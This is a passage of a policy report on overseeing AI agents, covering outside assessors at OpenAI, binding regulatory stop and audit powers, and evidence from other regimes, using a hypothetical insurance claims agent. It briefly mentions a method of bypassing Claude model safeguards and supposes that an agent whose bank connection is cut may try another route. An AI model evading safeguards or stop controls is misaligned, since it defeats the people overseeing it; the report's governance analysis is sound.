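Some of the assessors agree that the access is limited. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Nightingale's researchers fear that Apollo won't be able to reach a definitive result. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI has voluntarily invited credible assessors, and thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House Accord. But he also thinks that they don't meet Altman's commitment and that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

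OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, says assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

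Both sides can be right, since access can be deep and still cover only a few systems. A pilot is a fair way to begin work this sensitive. The planned follow-up with Transluce will be a good test of OpenAI's reply. If access is no broader by mid-2027, the critics' reading will look much stronger.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Assessors depend on employees who will talk to them, so a company can weaken outside oversight without changing the contract. This is why a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI attracted so much attention. The Associated Press reported on 9 October 2026 that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust." OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

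Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they never believed they had exceeded their job mandates. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as the work went on. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he discussed this with board members and executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked IT to remove that access, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

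They also deny leaking to the press. They feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts, and that OpenAI might use the dismissal as a reason to restrict METR's access. OpenAI has since signed a new agreement with METR, so the relationship continues, but it is much harder to observe whether OpenAI's employees now speak less freely to assessors.

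It's unclear from the public statements who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. But if the letter is correct that OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation, employees had to guess what they could tell an assessor. Clear rules would have protected staff who followed them and made a real breach easier to prove.

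The insurer should settle this before its assessor arrives. It could give every employee the right to speak to the assessor in private, list the few things employees may not disclose, such as customers' medical records, and require the risk committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has worked with the assessor. The committee should hear the employee's account before it decides, because an appeal after the employee has left will do little to reassure the remaining colleagues.

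## The case for legal powers: audit rights and binding orders

Suppose the insurer's outside assessor tells management to halve the agent's intake because reviewers catch only 38% of its mistakes, and management refuses. If the board sides with management, the intake will stay the same. A regulator with the power to issue binding orders could still require the cut. A company must obey a binding order by a deadline or face a sanction.

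An adviser depends on the goodwill of the organisation it advises, and that goodwill tends to fade when the advice is expensive to follow. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how the law halts dangerous systems, gives an older example. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," because members would have quit.

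Voluntary oversight also misses companies that never agree to it. An insurer that suspects its agent is bad has a good reason not to invite an assessor, so the companies that volunteer may be the ones that least need assessment.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database to see what it would have taken to stop the system. Nobody had stopped it in 972 of them. In 632 of these, a stop would have required a legal power or a technology that didn't yet exist, and the gap was legal in 506. This supports the case for legal powers, although the figure depends heavily on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For the most autonomous systems, however, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 incidents, most of which involved vehicles or robots. An order to stop an agent will achieve little unless the law also requires companies to build a way to stop it.

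### From a named duty to a fine

For the insurer's agent, the table shows one way to arrange the powers a law could give a regulator, from the mildest to the most severe. This arrangement is a proposal, and no existing law matches it.

| Power | What triggers it | Proof needed | Who can challenge it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate with named duties | The agent decides more than a set number of claims | The number of claims | The insurer, if it thinks the law doesn't cover it | The insurer stops using the agent |
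| Demand for information | A quarterly date or a specific question | None, but the regulator states its purpose | The insurer, over scope or secrecy | The insurer answers in full |
| Inspection and audit | Conflicting figures, a complaint or random selection | A stated reason, except for random visits | The insurer, over records unrelated to the agent | The regulator delivers written findings |
| Recommendation that needs an answer | A weakness that an audit finds | Written evidence | Nobody, since the insurer may refuse | The insurer adopts it or gives reasons for refusing |
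| Corrective order with a deadline | A broken duty or a limit exceeded | Evidence that the breach probably happened | The insurer or provider, before a tribunal | A new test shows that the correction worked |
| Suspension | Serious harm that is under way or imminent | Credible evidence, even if incomplete | The insurer or provider, at a hearing within days | The order expires, or the agent passes a stated test |
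| Withdrawal | A missed deadline, or a risk that correction can't remove | A full evaluation | The insurer or provider, at a full hearing | The provider submits a changed agent for evaluation |
| Penalty | A broken duty, a disobeyed order or a false answer | Full proof after a hearing | The company concerned, before a court | The company pays, but other orders remain in force |

Everything else depends on the mandate, because a regulator can only enforce duties that the law specifies. The insurer's lawyers could dispute the meaning of a duty to "use AI responsibly" much more easily than that of a duty to check 400 random claims a quarter. A law can also require reports without specifying what should follow. California and New York require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to state offices. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the office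 must do with a report, or ensures that it has the expertise or authority to intervene.

Demands for information take little effort, but they rely on honest answers. An audit right lets the regulator inspect records and systems and question staff without relying on what the company chooses to show. At the insurer, the regulator would draw the sample of claims itself and ask reviewers in private how long they spend on each one. Staff need protection for this to work. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, but not to an outside assessor. This is a notable gap now that AI companies are inviting assessors in.

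How much evidence a regulator needs should depend on how much harm a mistaken order would do. When the insurer's agent sent 12 payments to a fraudster, credible evidence would have justified suspending automatic payments the same afternoon. People could have made urgent payments by hand, and a false alarm would have wasted some staff time. Withdrawing the agent for good would do far more harm if the order were mistaken, so the regulator should first have to show that the insurer can't fix the fault.

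A reasonable compromise is to keep an order in force when a company appeals, but require a tribunal to decide within days whether it should stay in force until the full hearing. If every appeal suspended the order, a company with good lawyers could keep a faulty agent running for months. But a mistaken order that always stayed in force during an appeal could ruin a small provider before anyone heard its case.

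Lawmakers seem to have thought least about how an agent resumes work. Perez proposes that emergency orders give reasons, expire after a short period unless the regulator shows again that they are necessary, and state who may certify that the conditions for resuming are met. For the insurer, an order might let the agent return to its full workload once reviewers catch at least 140 of 200 seeded cases chosen by the regulator. Without such a condition, the insurer wouldn't know what to fix, and the regulator could keep changing its requirements.

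### How an EU authority would deal with the insurer's agent

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, the EU AI Act treats the insurer's agent as high-risk, and the national market surveillance authority suspects the agent of underpaying customers. The suspicion might come from an incident report or from customers, who can complain under Article 85, although the authority only has to take their complaints into account.

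The authority would start with documents. Article 74 entitles it to full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system, through a remote connection where appropriate. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The insurer, as the deployer, must cooperate under Article 26 and hand over its logs. But the Act doesn't require the insurer to measure its reviewers' catch rate, so the authority can't obtain that figure if nobody has measured it.

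If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system under Article 79. What it does next depends on what it finds:

| Finding | What the authority must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The system breaks the Act's requirements | Order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most | 79 |
| The company misses that deadline | Prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself | 79 |
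| The system complies but still presents a risk | Require all appropriate measures to remove the risk | 82 |
| Formal faults persist, such as missing technical documentation | Restrict, prohibit or recall the system | 83 |

Withdrawal prevents further supply, so it could leave the insurer's copy of the agent running. Recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. According to Perez, only this definition extends the authorities' powers to a system already in use. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for the people who oversee the agent, but the authority has no right to use it.

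In fifteen working days, the insurer's agent would decide about 23,000 claims, and at this quarter's error rate about 740 of the final decisions would be wrong. The insurer could stop the agent sooner under its own duty to suspend a risky agent, but Perez calls this kind of trigger "self-judging" because the regulated company decides whether the threshold has been crossed. The insurer would also depend heavily on the provider's instructions.

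EU market surveillance rules from 2019 protect companies by requiring the authority to state its reasons and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give a company at least ten working days to respond before it decides. The company can then use the remedies available under national law. If the EU finds a measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict that system too. But the Act doesn't specify who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

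Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties of providers and deployers. Giving false or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion, the higher limit would be €60 million, compared with roughly €1.2 million in payment errors this quarter. The authority already has its powers, but most of the duties it would enforce against the insurer don't start until December 2027.

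The European Commission's AI Office instead oversees the general-purpose model underneath the agent. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the model's provider under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power is worded as a "request," but a provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

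One decision about a model could affect thousands of agents in every member state, so the AI Office has much greater reach than a national authority, but it is further from the claims files. If the underpayments came from one model misreading one insurer's policies, neither body would see the whole problem. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of enforcement and could delay intervention. A fixed rule would help by requiring whichever authority first receives evidence to act until the two agree on which should lead.

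### Forty instruments and seven binding stops

The EU Act is unusual in having stopping powers at all. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks, in the October 2026 version of the study. Only seven contain a binding requirement of any kind to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping it possible:

| Instrument | Who can or must act | Trigger |
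|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers suspend use; authorities remove systems and models from the market | A risk or a breach |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer disables the labelling of AI content |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances |
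| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop the service; regulators may order a stop | A major security threat; refusal to correct faults |
| Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's AI law | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | A breach that an investigation confirms |
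| Vietnam's AI law | Companies suspend or recall the system; state agencies can require it | A serious incident |

Perez finds none of the seven complete, because none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve, or when the system may run again. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. In Korea, it is unclear which agency would order a shutdown in a real emergency because so many can, although the shutdown power looks strong as written.

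Company frameworks fill few of these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold development or deployment in certain circumstances, but their frameworks have no procedure for stopping a model that is already running. Even a company that has promised to halt may continue development. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but kept developing it. That may have been sensible, but OpenAI made the judgement itself.

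Perez's count of seven laws understates the existing powers because it excludes laws that govern older activities in which companies now use AI. Texas, for example, must suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't safe to operate. It also bars those who review medical treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly. A health insurer in Texas could face a stricter rule than any in the survey's seven laws.

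A better stop power is hard to write because an agent runs in several places at once. Perez lists six points where someone could interrupt it: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips, and the electricity supply. Different companies control these points. If the insurer cuts the agent's connection to the bank, the agent may try another route. If the provider switches off the model, a payment the agent has already ordered may still go through. Cutting the power might destroy the logs investigators need.

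An order to "stop the agent" should therefore specify which controls to use and in what sequence. At the insurer, a sensible order would block new payments at the bank, save the logs, shut down the agent's program and then list every payment still in progress. Staff would take over urgent claims. Perez recommends that every company whose help is needed agree on such a plan before deployment. The companies should also verify who sent a stop command, because attackers could easily shut down an agent that obeys any plausible order.

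### UK regulators and the laws they already have

The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so its regulators are applying older laws to agents. The regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), outlines how existing laws apply to personal AI agents, which act for consumers.

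On 16 November the regulators followed this with a letter to ministers setting out what they expect from companies bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators." Companies that can choose when to talk to a regulator will sometimes do so late. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, notes that the forum also has no power to break a deadlock among the four regulators it coordinates.

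The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has more power over companies like the insurer. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress.

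These expectations rest on duties that firms already have. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), firms must avoid foreseeable harm to customers, and existing requirements cover monitoring customers' outcomes and putting problems right. The FCA therefore wouldn't need to wait for an AI law to ask a British version of the insurer why its reviewers miss most of the agent's mistakes. Comparing insurers would be harder, because the published accounts of the FCA's expectations give no error rate, sample size or reporting interval.

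Older powers also cover only the activities that the older law regulates. The FCA told technology companies that they may need authorisation if their agents arrange credit, give financial advice or provide payment services, whatever the companies call themselves. It says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. But an agent that only presents information today might start moving money after an update, and the company has to notice that the agent's new activity is regulated. The FCA plans to keep assessing products as they change, which is a good response if it has enough staff. The position of agents that deal with public services is less certain. Loosemore complains that no senior figure in government has published a plan for them.

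### The order against Anthropic's models

The United States used an older law much more abruptly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

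The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its exact legal basis. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

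Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method, and the government allowed access again in stages, ending with a worldwide return on 1 July. The reopening was better designed than the order, because the remedy addressed a specific fault and evidence that it worked came before wider access. Few of the laws in the survey require a similar process.

The order succeeded in removing the models, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the cyber-defenders who were using it to protect infrastructure. If the insurer's agent had run on Fable 5, the insurer would have lost it without warning for 19 days and had to find people to decide roughly 21,000 claims. A published procedure could have allowed a short transition for low-risk customers. It could also have tested whether a ban on foreign nationals was a sensible response to a fault that an American could exploit just as easily.

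The government could apply pressure without an order, as it did when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at its request. OpenAI complied under protest, although the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive doesn't specify who may halt a deployment, and its section on early government access to models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

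### Two American proposals for blocking a model

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. After a defined incident, the secretary of homeland security would have explicit power to order proportionate measures, from slowing the system to shutting it down. The developer would have to preserve the model and its records.

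Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

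| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security | A court, at the government's request |
| What the government must show | A defined incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| When a judge is involved | After the order | Before the model is blocked |

The Kill Switch Act allows faster action after an incident, but it can't prevent the first one. Anthropic's draft would allow action before any harm, but only under a very demanding standard. On the public facts, the June order would have been hard to justify under either test. Anthropic disputed that anyone had shown harm, and a narrow way around the safeguards is weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

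The Kill Switch Act also sets out an appeals process. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, while the order stayed in force. Review in a federal appeals court would be available within 60 days. But Perez observes that the bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for resuming operation. Combining the two proposals would be better than either alone. The secretary could order a stop of a few days on credible evidence of imminent harm, and would need a judge's approval to extend it.

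Both proposals address catastrophes. Their drafters wouldn't count the insurer underpaying ten thousand customers as one, so insurance regulators would still supervise an ordinary claims agent.

### Objections to binding orders, and how to design around them

Anthropic objected in February 2026 that requiring human approval of every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The objection is sound, since nobody at the insurer could read a million tool calls a quarter. An order can avoid this problem by setting a result and leaving the method to the company. For example, a regulator could require the insurer to cut its error rate on irreversible decisions to below 3% within 60 days. The insurer could then add reviewers, lower the payment limit or buy a better agent.

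A prescribed step can still make sense temporarily, because results take time to measure. If a second approval took half an hour for each of the agent's roughly 11 irreversible payments a day, the insurer would need less than one extra full-time employee to protect customers' money while it looked for the fault. The approval rule should expire once the new error rate is known, or people will keep following it without asking whether it is still needed.

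Regulators may also lack the expertise to give good orders. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents requires deep technical knowledge and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. Perez adds that companies using AI depend on its provider far more than an airline depends on an aircraft manufacturer, because airlines have their own engineers and flight data, as well as support from independent accident investigators. The law can let regulators hire outside experts and charge the company for them. It can also require the company to prove that its agent is safe to restart, so the regulator judges the evidence instead of producing it.

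These measures help, but they don't create more experts. The people qualified to examine the most capable models often work for organisations that the AI companies also invite in. If a regulator refused to hire anyone a company had recently paid, it would have even fewer people to choose from. No design feature solves this shortage quickly. It is a much smaller problem for the insurer, because an experienced insurance examiner can judge the insurer's claims without knowing how the model works.

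The June order makes it easy to imagine a government using such powers to punish a company it dislikes or help a favoured rival. A narrow legal trigger, published reasons, automatic expiry and a quick hearing before an independent judge would all make this harder. Details that could help an attacker can go in a confidential annex that the judge reads. But no procedure can stop a government from choosing its first target for political reasons and then following every rule. Publishing every order, and every decision by the regulator not to act, would at least let others look for a pattern.

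Finally, orders and audits may favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. The insurer's 500 sampled reviews take 250 hours a quarter, or nine seconds for each of its 100,000 claims. A small insurer with 2,000 claims would need almost as large a sample for the same precision, which would take up to seven and a half minutes per claim. The EU Act caps small companies' fines at the lower of the two limits, and the Kill Switch Act exempts developers below its thresholds, but neither reduces the work of reviewing a sample. A regulator could let small insurers share a sample if they had similar policies and used the same version of the agent, but each would still have to check its own irreversible payments.

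## Whether binding powers change conduct: evidence from other regimes and AI incidents

The insurer would probably halve its agent's intake sooner if a regulator ordered it to than if an assessor recommended it. It is hard to say how much sooner, because companies also make changes when they fear bad publicity or had already planned them, and they can neglect an order if nobody checks. Regulators have issued too few orders about AI agents to measure the difference, so most of the evidence comes from older regimes, where the power to give orders has had very mixed results.

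### Deadlines for fixing security flaws

A US government cybersecurity programme came close to being a natural experiment on whether orders change conduct more than advice alone. In 2021 the country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, began publishing a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were already using, with a deadline for fixing each one. Anyone could read the catalogue, but only civilian federal agencies had to meet the deadlines, under a binding operational directive.

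*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compared the two groups using internet scans by Bitsight, a security company. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations. The agencies therefore still missed the deadline for almost half of those flaws.

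CISA's figures show a similar pattern. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of catalogued flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans. CISA scanned both groups, so a lack of information is less likely to explain the slower progress of the unbound organisations. But CISA was reporting on its own programme and gave no starting levels, so a 72% fall could mean from 50% to 14% or from 5% to 1.4%.

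The main confounder is that federal agencies differ from other organisations in more than their legal duties. They have a government dashboard that lists their open flaws. They also tend to be large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees fixed flaws faster. But government bodies as a whole were among the slowest to fix flaws, so being part of a government doesn't explain the federal agencies' lead. Bitsight could also detect only about a fifth of the catalogue, mostly flaws visible from the internet.

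Fear of attack also had a large effect. Organisations fixed flaws known to be used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other flaws in the catalogue, although nobody's legal duties differed between the two groups. They also fixed catalogued flaws much faster than uncatalogued ones, in a median of 174 days compared with 621. Some of that gap reflects severity, since nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the rest. There was almost no gap among flaws of medium severity.

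An earlier directive shows that an order can change conduct when the body that issues it also checks the results. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which CISA later became part of, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that its scans had found. Agencies had faced no such deadline before. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the results in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020). Agencies fixed 87% of the flaws on time by 2017, and about 2,500 of 3,600 over four years. DHS verified these repairs itself. It blamed a later decline on a 35-day government shutdown.

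Orders took longer to carry out when they required new equipment. A 2016 directive gave agencies 45 days to deal with vulnerable firewalls and other network devices. Only half had done so within six months, and compliance took about two years, according to Smart Cities Dive, partly because agencies had to replace obsolete devices. A regulator that gave the insurer 45 days to hire and train 20 claims reviewers might see similar delays.

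GAO found that the department also did not consistently check what agencies reported about other directives. The department completed only 61 of 142 required assessments of the government's most important systems in 2018, and 73 of 142 in 2019.

According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines. Agency heads still answer to superiors and have budgets to defend, which is not true of private insurers in the same way, so the improvement might be smaller if a regulator gave companies deadlines without penalties.

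In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced this system with one that requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), agencies now report the status of flaws automatically, or by hand every two weeks if they can't, and one class of known flaws has no fixed deadline. The new system is a sensible use of limited staff, but it will make figures from before and after the change harder to compare. The on-time rate could rise simply because the slowest repairs no longer have a deadline.

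### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors in the United States have much stronger powers than CISA. They can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, or in some circumstances have it closed. They told Silicon Valley Bank about its weaknesses for years before it failed in March 2023, but didn't use most of those powers.

The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had found problems at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them. The supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, according to the Federal Reserve's list. Twelve of the 31 were in the more urgent category, "matters requiring immediate attention." Two of the twelve concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals and had been open for 16 months.

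GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reviewed 16 of the findings on Silicon Valley Bank and judged that examiners had clearly explained the corrections needed in all of them, so the bank could hardly have misunderstood the advice. The examiners lacked a clear rule for when to take stronger action. Their procedures listed ten factors to consider, including the number of open findings, but didn't specify how many were too many. The bank had about three times as many open findings as the average bank in its supervisory group.

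Some examiners also doubted that their superiors would support them. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its IT, a mild enforcement action in which a bank commits to corrections. They later dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

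Supervisors finally began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank closed eight months later. According to GAO, by 28 March 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated that the failure would cost its deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

The FDIC was also reluctant to escalate its concerns at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. It was Signature's main federal supervisor, and GAO examined 69 of the concerns it had raised there. The FDIC did not substantially lower the bank's rating until the day before it failed, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

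The case is weaker evidence about what orders achieve, because supervisors never issued the important ones. An order in 2022 might have come too late, since the bank had already bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. The number of open findings may also overstate how much the bank still had to fix. American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* describes delays in confirming that banks had made their corrections.

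Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion, arguing that specific criteria could leave examiners less room to respond to new risks. That is a reasonable argument for letting examiners act early, but they could still do so under a minimum rule that required them to escalate any urgent finding still open after a year or explain in writing why not. In August 2023 the FDIC adopted a milder version, which requires examiners to consider escalating uncorrected concerns at the end of an examination cycle and to justify a decision not to.

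### Recommendations that agencies may refuse

GAO can't order an agency to do anything. It publishes its recommendations, tracks what agencies do about them, and reports to Congress, which controls their budgets. In each fiscal year from 2022 to 2024, by GAO's own count, agencies had implemented between 70% and 77% of the recommendations it made four years earlier. That appears better than the federal agencies' record of meeting binding one-week deadlines.

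The two rates measure very different things. GAO can choose recommendations that it expects agencies to accept, and an agency may agree because it was already planning the change. Agencies also have four years to act, instead of a week. At its current pace, the insurer's agent would decide 1.6 million claims in four years, so a similar success rate would do little to reassure its customers.

The history of early-warning rules for banks better shows what happens when an agency is unwilling to act. US law requires supervisors to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. But capital often falls late in a bank's decline, and in 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers. They considered the idea but didn't adopt it, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

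Congress had meanwhile ordered a similar reform in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which directed the Federal Reserve to write early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies based on capital and other measures. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but had not finalised it when GAO reported in March 2024. Neither advice nor a legal duty had produced this kind of reform, probably because neither came with a firm deadline or a consequence for delay.

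After the bank failures, GAO made five more recommendations on escalation, two to the Federal Reserve and three to the FDIC. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed. The FDIC generally agreed with two but rejected the third, which was to rotate the managers responsible for large banks. When a refusal is public, Congress can at least ask for reasons, which would be harder if the advice were private.

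### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board whose decisions about individual posts bind the company unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta must also respond publicly within 60 days to the board's policy recommendations, which are not binding.

In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board used both its binding and its advisory powers in one case. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. The facts, the company and the board were the same for the order and the recommendation, so the case looks like strong evidence that binding powers change conduct.

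But removing one video is a much smaller step for Meta than suspending a head of government, and it might have refused the second request even if both had been advisory. This difference is also the main confounder in the board's wider record. Meta has generally followed the rulings on single posts, which are easy to carry out. By the board's count, it has implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 policy recommendations, which can affect millions of posts. However, "progress" is a broad category, and the board relies on Meta for much of its evidence about what has changed.

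The equivalent for the insurer would be an assessor that could reverse any single claim decision but only recommend that the insurer change the agent. The insurer might obey every reversal and still keep underpaying ten thousand customers.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has a binding law on automated hiring tools, but there is very little visible compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city can fine them up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

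For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing found no bias, never checked for it, or doesn't use such a tool.

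In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but job candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer has used. Small fines may also have contributed to the poor results, but larger ones would have made little difference while the department missed most potential violations.

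### What stopped harmful AI systems

The last section cited Perez's finding that nobody had stopped the AI system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Perez started with 1,480 records from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database and used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 separately. Perez settled disagreements between the models by rules fixed in advance or by personal judgement. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

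In 241 of these incidents, something did stop the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or another private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or infrastructure provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical safeguard stopped it automatically | 32 |

Agencies and courts together stopped harmful AI in 99 cases, and private organisations did so in 110. Legal orders are therefore an important way to stop it, but private decisions are at least as common. The count doesn't fully separate the two, because a company may withdraw a product when it expects an order.

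The 80% figure also depends on a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawals made after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez coded the incident as having no stop. The 80% therefore includes some incidents that did draw a response.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system with an existing power or control and didn't. These cases resemble Silicon Valley Bank, and new legal powers wouldn't have helped unless someone had been more willing to use them. In the other 632, the power or the technology was missing. Which one was missing varied greatly with the type of harm:

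| Type of harm | Legal power missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as false or fabricated content | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending, is one of the cases with a legal gap. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew for years, and defendants challenged it, but no court or other body halted it. A claims agent that underpays would probably belong in the economic row, where the gap was nearly always a lack of legal power.

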